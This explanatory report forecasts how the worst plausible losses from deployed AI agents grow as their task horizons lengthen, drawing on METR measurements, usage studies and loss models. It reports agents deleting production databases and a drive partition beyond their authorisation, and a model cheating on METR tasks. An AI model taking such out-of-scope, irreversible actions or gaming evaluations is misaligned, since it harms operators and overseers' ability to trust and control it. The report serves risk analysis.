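# How the worst plausible failure of deployed AI agents changes as they take on longer tasks

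## What is being forecast

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, over several steps, towards a goal a person has set. A chatbot might draft a reply to an unhappy customer for a person to act on, while an agent can look up the order, decide that the customer deserves a refund and send the money. Companies use agents to write and run software, answer customers and handle payments, and are giving them longer tasks. The usual measure of this progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it.

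Longer tasks could make an agent's mistakes more damaging. Forecasting how much more damaging first requires defining "the worst failure", which can refer to several different quantities.

### Basic terms

Researchers disagree about what counts as an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes any AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or sending messages. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 publicly reported incidents, treats autonomy as a matter of degree, based on how much work a system does between points of human involvement.

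Delegated authority is everything an agent's permissions, credentials and spending limits allow it to change. It can be wider than anyone intended. In one case that Wang and colleagues describe, a coding agent was doing routine work in a test environment for the company PocketOS, using an access token issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed it to delete live data, and in about nine seconds the agent deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that the reach of a mistake depends on what the agent is effectively able to do, and that a warning in the prompt does not reduce that ability.

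The PocketOS deletion was also an out-of-scope action, meaning an action on something outside what the operator authorised, whatever the agent's reason. The operator had not authorised the deletion, although the token permitted it.

Unattended time is how long an agent acts between one human check or approval of its work and the next. Anthropic measures something close to this in its coding agent, Claude Code, by timing each turn from when the agent starts work until it stops. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Turn length doesn't exactly match unattended time, because some users watch the agent while it works and interrupt it.

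Detection delay, the time between a harmful action and someone noticing it, can last far longer than the agent's own work. Lovable, a tool that builds websites, wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. According to Wang and colleagues, more than 170 applications went live with the flaw.

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo with reasonable effort or expense. While clearing the cache of a single project, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Irreversible actions can also be minor. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, and gives the example of sending an email to a customer. Other actions fall in between. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed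 framework for evaluating deployed AI systems, has a separate class for actions that people can reverse only with effort or compensation. A mistaken refund probably belongs in that class, because the company can ask for the money back and will recover some of it.

Realized harm is a consequence that a real party suffered, as opposed to a failure demonstrated only in a test. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public disclosures, illustrates the difference with two events from 2025. In one, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live production database, which counts as realized harm. In the other, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer, so it does not count.

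A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a safeguard. For example, an agent might try to delete a live database but fail because its account lacks permission.

A heavy tail is a pattern of losses in which rare events can be large enough to outweigh all the others combined. If a company makes a thousand errors that cost $100 each and one that costs $10 million, the single error costs a hundred times as much as the rest combined. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in their own names, expect harm from agents to follow this pattern. They reason from the kind of harm involved and use illustrative numbers, so the claim remains a modelling assumption.

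### Three meanings of "the worst failure"

People sometimes use "worst plausible failure" to mean the largest loss seen so far. That figure is a fact, but it describes past agents with the permissions they had then. It also can't fall as agents become safer, and it rises only after a larger loss, even if the danger has been growing for some time.

Others use "worst plausible failure" to mean the most damage an agent's permissions would allow. An engineer can work this out from a list of credentials without knowing how likely any failure is. Fire insurers have used a similar figure. According to *Occurrence and Aggregate Probable Maximal Loss*, a technical guide to insurance mathematics in the aggregate documentation, underwriters in the early 1900s estimated a "probable maximal loss", which assumed that a building's fire protection worked, and a "maximum foreseeable loss", which assumed that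 it failed. For a large office building, the probable maximal loss might be four to six floors, and the maximum foreseeable loss everything within the four walls. The most damage an agent's permissions would allow resembles the maximum foreseeable loss. It helps in deciding what to restrict, but as a forecast it treats a freak accident the same as a likely one, and it changes only when someone changes the permissions.

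The third meaning attaches a probability. It is a loss that the year's largest failure has only a small stated chance of exceeding. Insurers use the same idea for natural disasters, under the name occurrence exceedance probability: the chance that the largest loss in a year exceeds a given amount. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), published by the Casualty Actuarial Society, works through an invented coast that at most one hurricane hits each year:

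| Hurricane | Chance in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Category 5 | 0.3% | 15,000,000 |
| Category 4 | 0.6% | 8,000,000 |
| Category 3 | 1.1% | 5,000,000 |
| Category 2 | 3.0% | 3,000,000 |
| Category 1 | 4.0% | 1,000,000 |

Only the top two categories cost more than 5 million, and the chance that either occurs in a given year is about 0.9%. Someone who accepts a 1% chance of being wrong can therefore name 5 million as the worst plausible loss. The average annual loss on the same coast is 278,000, about an eighteenth of that.

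From here on, "worst plausible failure" has this third meaning, the loss that the largest single agent failure in a stated period has only a small stated chance of exceeding. This measure changes with oversight, authority and ability, even when no failure has caused a record loss. The forecaster must also state a period and a probability, so later events can count against the forecast. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) uses a similar but less exact measure for emergency planning, the "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of a risk once planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. It assesses accidents over five years and malicious threats over two, because malicious threats change faster.

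The choice of probability is a convention. Insurance rules commonly use a chance of 1 in 100, 1 in 200 or 1 in 250 a year, and a lower probability gives a larger loss. Forecasters must also specify whose failures they are counting. Suppose each agent failure, independently of the others, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing more than $10 million. With ten failures a year, the chance that the largest exceeds $10 million is about 1%. With a hundred failures, it is about 9.5%, even though no individual agent has become more dangerous. Growth in the number of agents can therefore raise the worst plausible failure on its own, so any effect of task length has to be separated from the effect of having more agents.

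The drawback of the third meaning is that nobody can yet measure it from public reports. Kumar and colleagues found that these reports contain too little information about agents' authority, the reversibility of their actions and the size of financial losses to analyze any of them. Any figure for agents therefore rests partly on models and judgment.

### Expected, stressed and tail loss

Expected loss is the average loss across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. It is the right figure for a budget. Nagaraj and Lee explain that banks cover expected losses on loans through the interest they charge and the provisions they set aside. Banks hold capital to cover the gap between that average and the loss in a very bad year, which the international formula sets at the 99.9% point of the loss distribution.

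Stressed loss is the loss under a stated severe but plausible scenario, and calculating it doesn't require estimating how likely the scenario is. An analyst might suppose that the monitoring system fails over a holiday, list the other assumptions and add up the damage. Reverse stress testing starts from a loss that would ruin the institution and looks for events that could cause it. Nagaraj and Lee think reverse stress testing suits AI agents because analysts usually cannot list the dangerous scenarios in advance.

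Tail losses are unlikely but large. One way to measure them is the threshold that losses exceed only with some small probability, and the worst plausible failure is a threshold of this kind. Another is the average of the losses beyond that threshold. The threshold alone doesn't show how large those losses are, and with a heavy tail they can be very large. Srivastava would allow a tail figure only where someone can defend the underlying loss distribution, and would otherwise report stress scenarios. That is sound advice for a single company with little history, but anyone forecasting losses from agents in general still has to put some probability on large ones, and should say how rough the estimate is.

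### A refund agent

Suppose a hypothetical agent can issue refunds of up to $500 and issues 2,000 an hour. A faulty rule could make it wrongly issue every refund at the limit, at a cost of $1 million an hour. The loss could reach $6 million if someone finds the error after six hours, or about $167,000 if they find it after ten minutes. A daily cap of $50,000 would limit the loss in both cases, since the agent would reach it after 100 refunds, or three minutes.

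The probabilities in this example are invented. In any year there is a 20% chance of a fault that lasts ten minutes and a 2% chance of one that lasts six hours within a single day, and the two never occur in the same year. In the agent's first year, the ten-minute fault occurs.

| Measure | No cap | $50,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss seen so far | $167,000 | $50,000 |
| Most the permissions allow in a year | $8.76 billion | $18.25 million |
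| Expected loss in a year | $153,000 | $11,000 |
| Stressed loss: a fault runs all weekend | $48 million | $100,000 |
| Worst plausible failure, 5% chance of exceeding | $167,000 | $50,000 |
| Worst plausible failure, 1% chance of exceeding | $6 million | $50,000 |

Without the cap, the worst plausible failure ranges from thousands to billions, even though the agent behaves the same way in every row. Moving from a 5% to a 1% standard multiplies it by 36. The cap removes almost all of the tail without making faults rarer, but only if the payment system enforces it. Srivastava, who also uses an imaginary refund agent, insists that limits on authority must not depend on the model's own output.

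Ordinary testing would not settle the matter. Srivastava calculates that a tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and at this agent's pace that rate would still allow about two bad refunds an hour. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but the $6 million loss comes from one bad rule that spoils every refund at once.

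The sum doesn't include task length. Paying one refund is a very short task, taking a clerk perhaps a couple of minutes, but the agent can still lose $6 million. Another agent might spend a week on a market report with access only to its own files, and the worst outcome would be a week of wasted work.

Task length matters only because longer tasks tend to bring more unattended time, more authority and new kinds of action. The effect on unattended time is the most direct, because few people want to approve every step of a long job. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Task length is only a loose guide to unattended time, since a time horizon measures how long a person would need and the agent may finish much sooner. Longer tasks also tend to require more authority. A company that wants an agent to run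 the whole refund desk may have to let it edit the refund rules, and perhaps the cap. Finally, an agent that can get past obstacles in a long task can take new kinds of action. If it can find and use another credential when the first one fails, it may be able to spend money that the $50,000 cap does not cover.

More capable agents could also reduce losses if they make fewer mistakes or catch their own. Expected loss might then fall while the worst plausible failure became more severe, particularly if people responded to the agents' good record by checking their work less often.

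Two questions therefore need evidence. The first is how much the severity of the worst plausible failure increases with task length, apart from the effect of running more agents. The second is whether there is a leading indicator, a measurement that worsens before serious incidents do, early enough to act on.

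## How fast task horizons and unattended use are growing

The best-known measurements of time horizons come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models' abilities. In November 2026 it reported that the length of tasks at which leading agents succeed half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. There is less evidence on how people use agents, including how long they leave them running and which actions they check. That evidence matters just as much for forecasting losses, because an agent's abilities can cause damage only if someone gives it the chance to use them.

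### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking out a certain type of file from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours.

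METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no successful human time for a task, a researcher estimates its length. An agent then attempts every task several times (about eight in the original study), and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

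Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. p is a logistic function of the logarithm of t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, if h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes.

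Those values are close to the results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put that model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour. The gap is wider than a constant chance of failure per minute would produce, and wider than in the original study, where 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

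Even an 80% success rate is too low for most work that nobody checks. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take far more tasks. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimated that it would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths. The published horizons are therefore a poor guide to rare failures, which determine the worst plausible failure. They also don't measure damage, and an agent that fails a METR task may only have left a program unfinished.

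### The record since March 2025

When METR first published the measure in March 2025, the best model's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). They also saw signs of faster growth from 2024.

METR soon began to run out of difficult tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original figures took human contractors eight hours or less, according to its February progress report (METR, 2026). In January 2026 it switched to a revised suite of about 230 tasks. That suite also had few tasks hard enough for the leading models, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, then used new, harder tasks with checkable answers, on which public models reached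 horizons of up to 27 hours.

| METR result published | Model | 50% horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes | Original suite |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | about 110 minutes | Original suite |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | Original suite |
| February 2026, corrected in March | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | Revised suite |
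| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours | New, harder tasks |

Task horizons grew from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months, which is about five doublings, or one every four months. That is close to METR's estimate of 3.6 months, even though the tasks changed during that period.

Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and about 10-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. Starting from 27 hours, it would reach about 89 hours in November 2027 at the slower rate and 272 hours at the faster one. It would pass 167 hours, which METR counts as a working month, in mid-2028 at the slower rate or around September 2027 at the faster one.

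These are extrapolations, and the past data can't be used to determine which is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, fitted four reasonable growth models to the results from the revised suite. All four models fit the past results equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

Ajeya Cotra's 2026 forecasts are also a reason for caution. In January Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the January forecast. The tasks had changed by then, so the comparison isn't exact, but a forecaster who relied on one surprising result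 would have overshot.

### How precise the figures are

Estimates of any one model's task horizon are very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, Cotra reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 software engineering tasks in the suite had an estimated length of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. That left so few unsolved tasks that the tests could hardly measure the model's limit.

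A few tasks can change a horizon estimate substantially. Removing the publicly available tasks cut METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the curve. In one check, METR pretended that Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and pushed the 50% point toward longer tasks. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon. Across the reasonable alternatives METR tried, 50% horizons for recent models fell by up to 35% and 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

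Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Fithian instead fitted a spline, a flexible curve, to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take a person half an hour are therefore barely harder for these systems than tasks that take two minutes, and difficulty rises much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

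Some of the apparent progress up to early 2025 came from crossing the flat stretch, where a longer horizon required little extra ability. The growth since then, from about 50 minutes upwards, lies outside that stretch, so Fithian's result gives no reason to dismiss it. The straight line is less certain, though, at lengths where METR has few tasks.

The human timings are another weak point, because METR's standard analysis treats them as exact. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the timings, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised horizons by 28% to 47%, since a failed attempt suggests that the task takes longer than the successful times show. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons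 by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. If METR's timings are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. The rate would change only if the error varied with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but could not test this without more data. METR worries about an error in the other direction, because the longest recorded times are probably the most exaggerated. It suggests that correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

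For forecasting, the growth rate of task horizons is much more certain than their length at any given time. There is good evidence that horizons grew several-fold in the past year, but an estimate that a particular agent can handle a 27-hour task needs a margin of error of at least a factor of two in either direction.

### From test tasks to real work

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent works alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent working five times as fast would finish a 27-hour task in about five and a half hours. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so the refund agent described earlier could run all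 year without doing a task longer than two minutes.

A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and success on individual tasks can vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that gives an agent the wrong kind of task may therefore see the same failure every time, so a single fault can spoil thousands of transactions.

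Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. Kwa reports that they are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. The main METR tasks are self-contained and have answers a program can check. In the original study, agents did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those in a changing environment, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks.

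Checkable answers also make it easier to train a model, because the developer can reward correct answers automatically. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this kind of training works best. Some tasks in METR's November tests called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness matters for losses because deciding whether an instruction still makes sense, or whether to stop and ask, often requires judgment without quick feedback.

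OpenAI has published figures from its own researchers' work, which is closer to ordinary use. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, rather than from improvement in the models.

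A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of very roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such differences prove the popular charts mislead. At an 80% success rate, he compares a horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from METR's data, with internal figures 133 times shorter at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times shorter at Google (about 9 minutes).

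Naam is right that real work is harder for agents than the benchmark, but those ratios overstate the disagreement with METR. METR's November measurement was 27 hours at 50% success, so its 80% horizon must be much shorter than the 26.7 hours in Naam's comparison. The two sets of task times may also come from different kinds of people. METR bases its horizons on how long tasks take people new to the project, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own work well. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on METR's software repairs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At that ratio, a job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours could take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours, a range that includes METR's figure. The ratio comes from a small set of repairs, so it shows only that both results could be right.

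### How long people leave agents running

The most detailed study of unattended use is the Anthropic study cited earlier. It drew on Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions and time each turn, and on a sample of 998,481 individual actions through Anthropic's public interface. The sample covers thousands of customers but doesn't show how one action led to the next. To protect privacy, an AI model classified the records, and staff could not inspect the underlying data.

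The median turn stayed close to 45 seconds during the study, but the longest turns grew longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It declined somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests the decline was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

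An average would not have shown this growth. The longest turns are more informative than the median for estimating the worst plausible failure, because a fault can do more damage when an agent runs for longer without a check. But they also depend on who is using the product. If many cautious beginners join, the percentile can fall even while the most trusting users let their agents run for longer.

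Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. Watching may work well for a slow mistake in code, but it would not have helped in the PocketOS case, where the deletion took about nine seconds.

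Claude Code also pauses on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. These pauses are a useful safeguard if they come at the right moments, but the study did not establish whether they do.

Across the public interface, 80% of actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions. Anthropic's checks showed that the classifier sometimes wrongly detected human involvement, so actual supervision was probably lower. But a customer might review the work later, outside the records Anthropic could see.

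About 8,000 actions, or 0.8% of a sample of just under a million, appeared irreversible, though some may have been tests or simulations. These averages count an email and a deleted database equally, and they do not show how many of the irreversible actions also lacked a human check. That number would be more useful for forecasting than either share alone.

Newer figures point to much heavier use, at least inside AI companies. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, for increasingly complex tasks. The Rundown AI reports that by October, agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, after an elevenfold increase. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the daily peak.

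Those 5.7 workdays amount to nearly 46 hours of running time every day. A researcher who spent eight hours watching one agent at a time would see less than a fifth of it. More of that time may still be supervised, since a person can follow several agents at once and software can monitor the rest. Even so, people cannot closely follow every action at this volume.

Anthropic has reported a similar change. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that the model completed most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. Staff at AI companies know these tools unusually well and have strong reasons to test their limits, so their habits may show how other people will later use them, but not how soon.

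### The gap between ability and use

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". It contrasts Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours with a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. Much of this gap could come from speed, since an agent five times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in an hour. People also have good reason not to leave an agent unattended on tasks of that length if it fails half the time.

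The growth of the longest turns is better evidence for the gap. They lengthened smoothly, without the jumps we would expect at each new release if ability alone set the limit. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session, averaged over all tasks, fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The gap also has ordinary causes. Users need time to learn what an agent does well, and Claude Code asks them to approve each action unless they change the setting.

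Risk can rise without a new model if users let agents run without approvals more often. Suppose that people who approve each action catch 90% of the harmful ones, and that nobody catches any in sessions without approvals. If the share of sessions without approvals rises from 20% to 40%, the proportion of harmful actions that get through rises from 28% to 46%, even though the agent makes the same mistakes. The 90% is invented, and the calculation ignores users who interrupt the agent to stop a harmful action.

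Longer runs make each loss larger. The uncapped refund agent, losing $1 million an hour, would lose about $417,000 if someone checked it after 25 minutes and $750,000 after 45. With the $50,000 daily cap, it would lose $50,000 in both cases. The effect of growing trust on the worst plausible failure therefore depends heavily on whether people keep limits like that in place.

A safety test before release would miss this kind of change, because the model stays the same while people trust it with more. The gap may close unevenly across fields. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample, and its users can often check the code by running it. Anthropic leaves open whether other fields will follow the same pattern, and notes that in law, medicine or finance the effort of checking an agent's work could slow the growth of trust. Because work in those fields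 is harder to check, mistakes would also take longer to find once people stopped checking every step.

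## Formal models linking longer tasks to larger losses

A time horizon measures only how often an agent succeeds. The worst plausible failure also depends on how often a run does harm, how many runs there are and how much damage each can do. Three simple models cover different parts of how these factors combine. There is too little public data to estimate most of the models' parameters for real agents, so many of the numbers below are illustrative.

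### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest model in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting minutes by the time a skilled human would need. Success then declines with task length in the same way that a radioactive isotope decays:

S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

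An agent's half-life, or 50% horizon, is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours. If the chance of success halves with each half-life added to a task's length, an agent with a 27-hour half-life would succeed on 81% of eight-hour tasks, 66% of 16-hour tasks and 25% of 54-hour tasks. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

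Ord reasons that a long task consists of many smaller ones. If the agent has to complete all of them, and each has an independent chance of ending the attempt, the chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length. An agent that completes a day's work half the time would then complete two days' work only a quarter of the time.

The model also gives horizons for higher success rates. An agent with a 27-hour half-life would have an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours, a 99% horizon of 23 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of just over two minutes. Ord calculated that if horizons doubled every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be about 22 months.

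### Testing the half-life

If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon must be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when Ord wrote, METR's figures were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the data. Later models are further from the prediction. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons from METR's data file, which give these ratios:

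| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |
| Constant failure rate | | | 0.32 |

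A uniform error in METR's human timings would not affect these ratios, because it would change both horizons by the same factor. The shape of METR's curve could affect them, since it tends to make 80% horizons too short and 50% horizons too long. But when METR fitted four curves to Opus 4.6's results and adjusted for noise in the human timings, the ratios were still only 0.17 to 0.20. METR regards these adjustments as very uncertain.

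Hamilton (2026) tested the constant rate more directly by fitting a Weibull curve to METR's data. This is a standard tool for studying how long people or machines survive, and it adds one parameter to Ord's formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

The failure rate stays constant during a task if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. This persuaded Ord, who accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that failure rates probably fall during a task, and put the typical k at about 0.6. That value implies a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons, much closer to METR's figures than 0.32.

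The change matters most for tasks far from the 50% horizon. These are the success rates for an agent with a 27-hour horizon:

| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| 1 hour | 97% | 91% |
| 8 hours | 81% | 72% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 54 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 1.4% | 13% |

If the agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on, instead of staying constant, the agent does better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. It fails about 1 in 80 two-minute tasks, compared with about 1 in 1,200 under a constant rate. Its 99% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, drops from 23 minutes to under 90 seconds.

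Even this curve is uncertain at very high success rates. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve and found that each was the better fit for seven models. The two curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success, but at 99.9% the Weibull horizon is at least ten times shorter. Ord reports a twentyfold gap at 99% and concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves where failures are very rare would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

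### What a falling failure rate would mean

Taken literally, a falling rate means that an agent ten hours into a task is less likely to fail in the next hour than in its first. It may have understood the problem by then, or learned to correct its mistakes. Hamilton found a k of about 0.37 for humans, which suggests that people's reliability improves faster than agents' as they work. Larger models failed less often overall, but their k was no closer to the human value. The data for comparing k across models are limited, particularly for weaker models that failed almost immediately.

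However, METR's scores record only whether an agent passed each task, not when it went wrong, so the falling failure rate is inferred from comparing tasks of different lengths. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on half of all tasks and five hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each. Its overall 50% horizon would be about 16 hours and its 80% horizon about 3.4 hours, a ratio of 0.21. The failure rate would appear to fall only because the agent had failed most of the hard tasks early. Ord made the same point about the human results, which combine people of different ability.

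How people should supervise agents depends on which explanation is correct. If agents become more reliable as they work, checks are most useful near the start. If the pattern comes from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, an agent that has run for ten hours without trouble is probably on an easy task, and its record is weak evidence of how it would handle a hard one. METR found that GPT-5 always passed some tasks of a given length and always failed others, which suggests that the mixture explains at least part of the pattern.

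### Failing a task and causing harm

None of these curves measures harm. A failed task may waste only computing time, and an agent can pass a task by doing something its operator would not have allowed.

Dividing the same amount of work into longer tasks doesn't necessarily produce more failures. Suppose a company has 8,000 hours of work for an agent with a 27-hour half-life. About 203 tasks will fail if it divides the work into one-hour tasks, and about 186 if it uses eight-hour tasks. With k at 0.6, the numbers are 732 and 284. Each eight-hour task is more likely to fail, but there are only an eighth as many. The danger comes from the extra unattended time and authority that longer tasks tend to bring.

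Pass-or-fail scoring also works poorly when agents cheat. Metavert reports that METR could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model cheated on tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. A model of harm needs to treat going out of bounds as a separate outcome from passing or failing.

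### Finishing, stopping or going out of scope

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models an agent that makes up to K attempts at a task. A run can end when the agent completes the task within its authority, when it stops safely by asking for help or reporting that the task is impossible, or when an out-of-scope action takes effect, which Bouke calls an escape. Otherwise the agent tries again.

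Let s, g and e be the chances that an attempt ends in completion, safe stopping or escape, given that the run has lasted that long. A monitor may also halt the run, with chance d. The total chance that the run ends on a given attempt is h = s + g + e + d. The probability of an escape within K attempts is the sum, over every attempt t, of the chance that the run reaches attempt t and then escapes:

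F(K) = Σ e(t) × [1 − h(1)] × … × [1 − h(t − 1)], for t from 1 to K

If the chances are the same on every attempt, this simplifies to:

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

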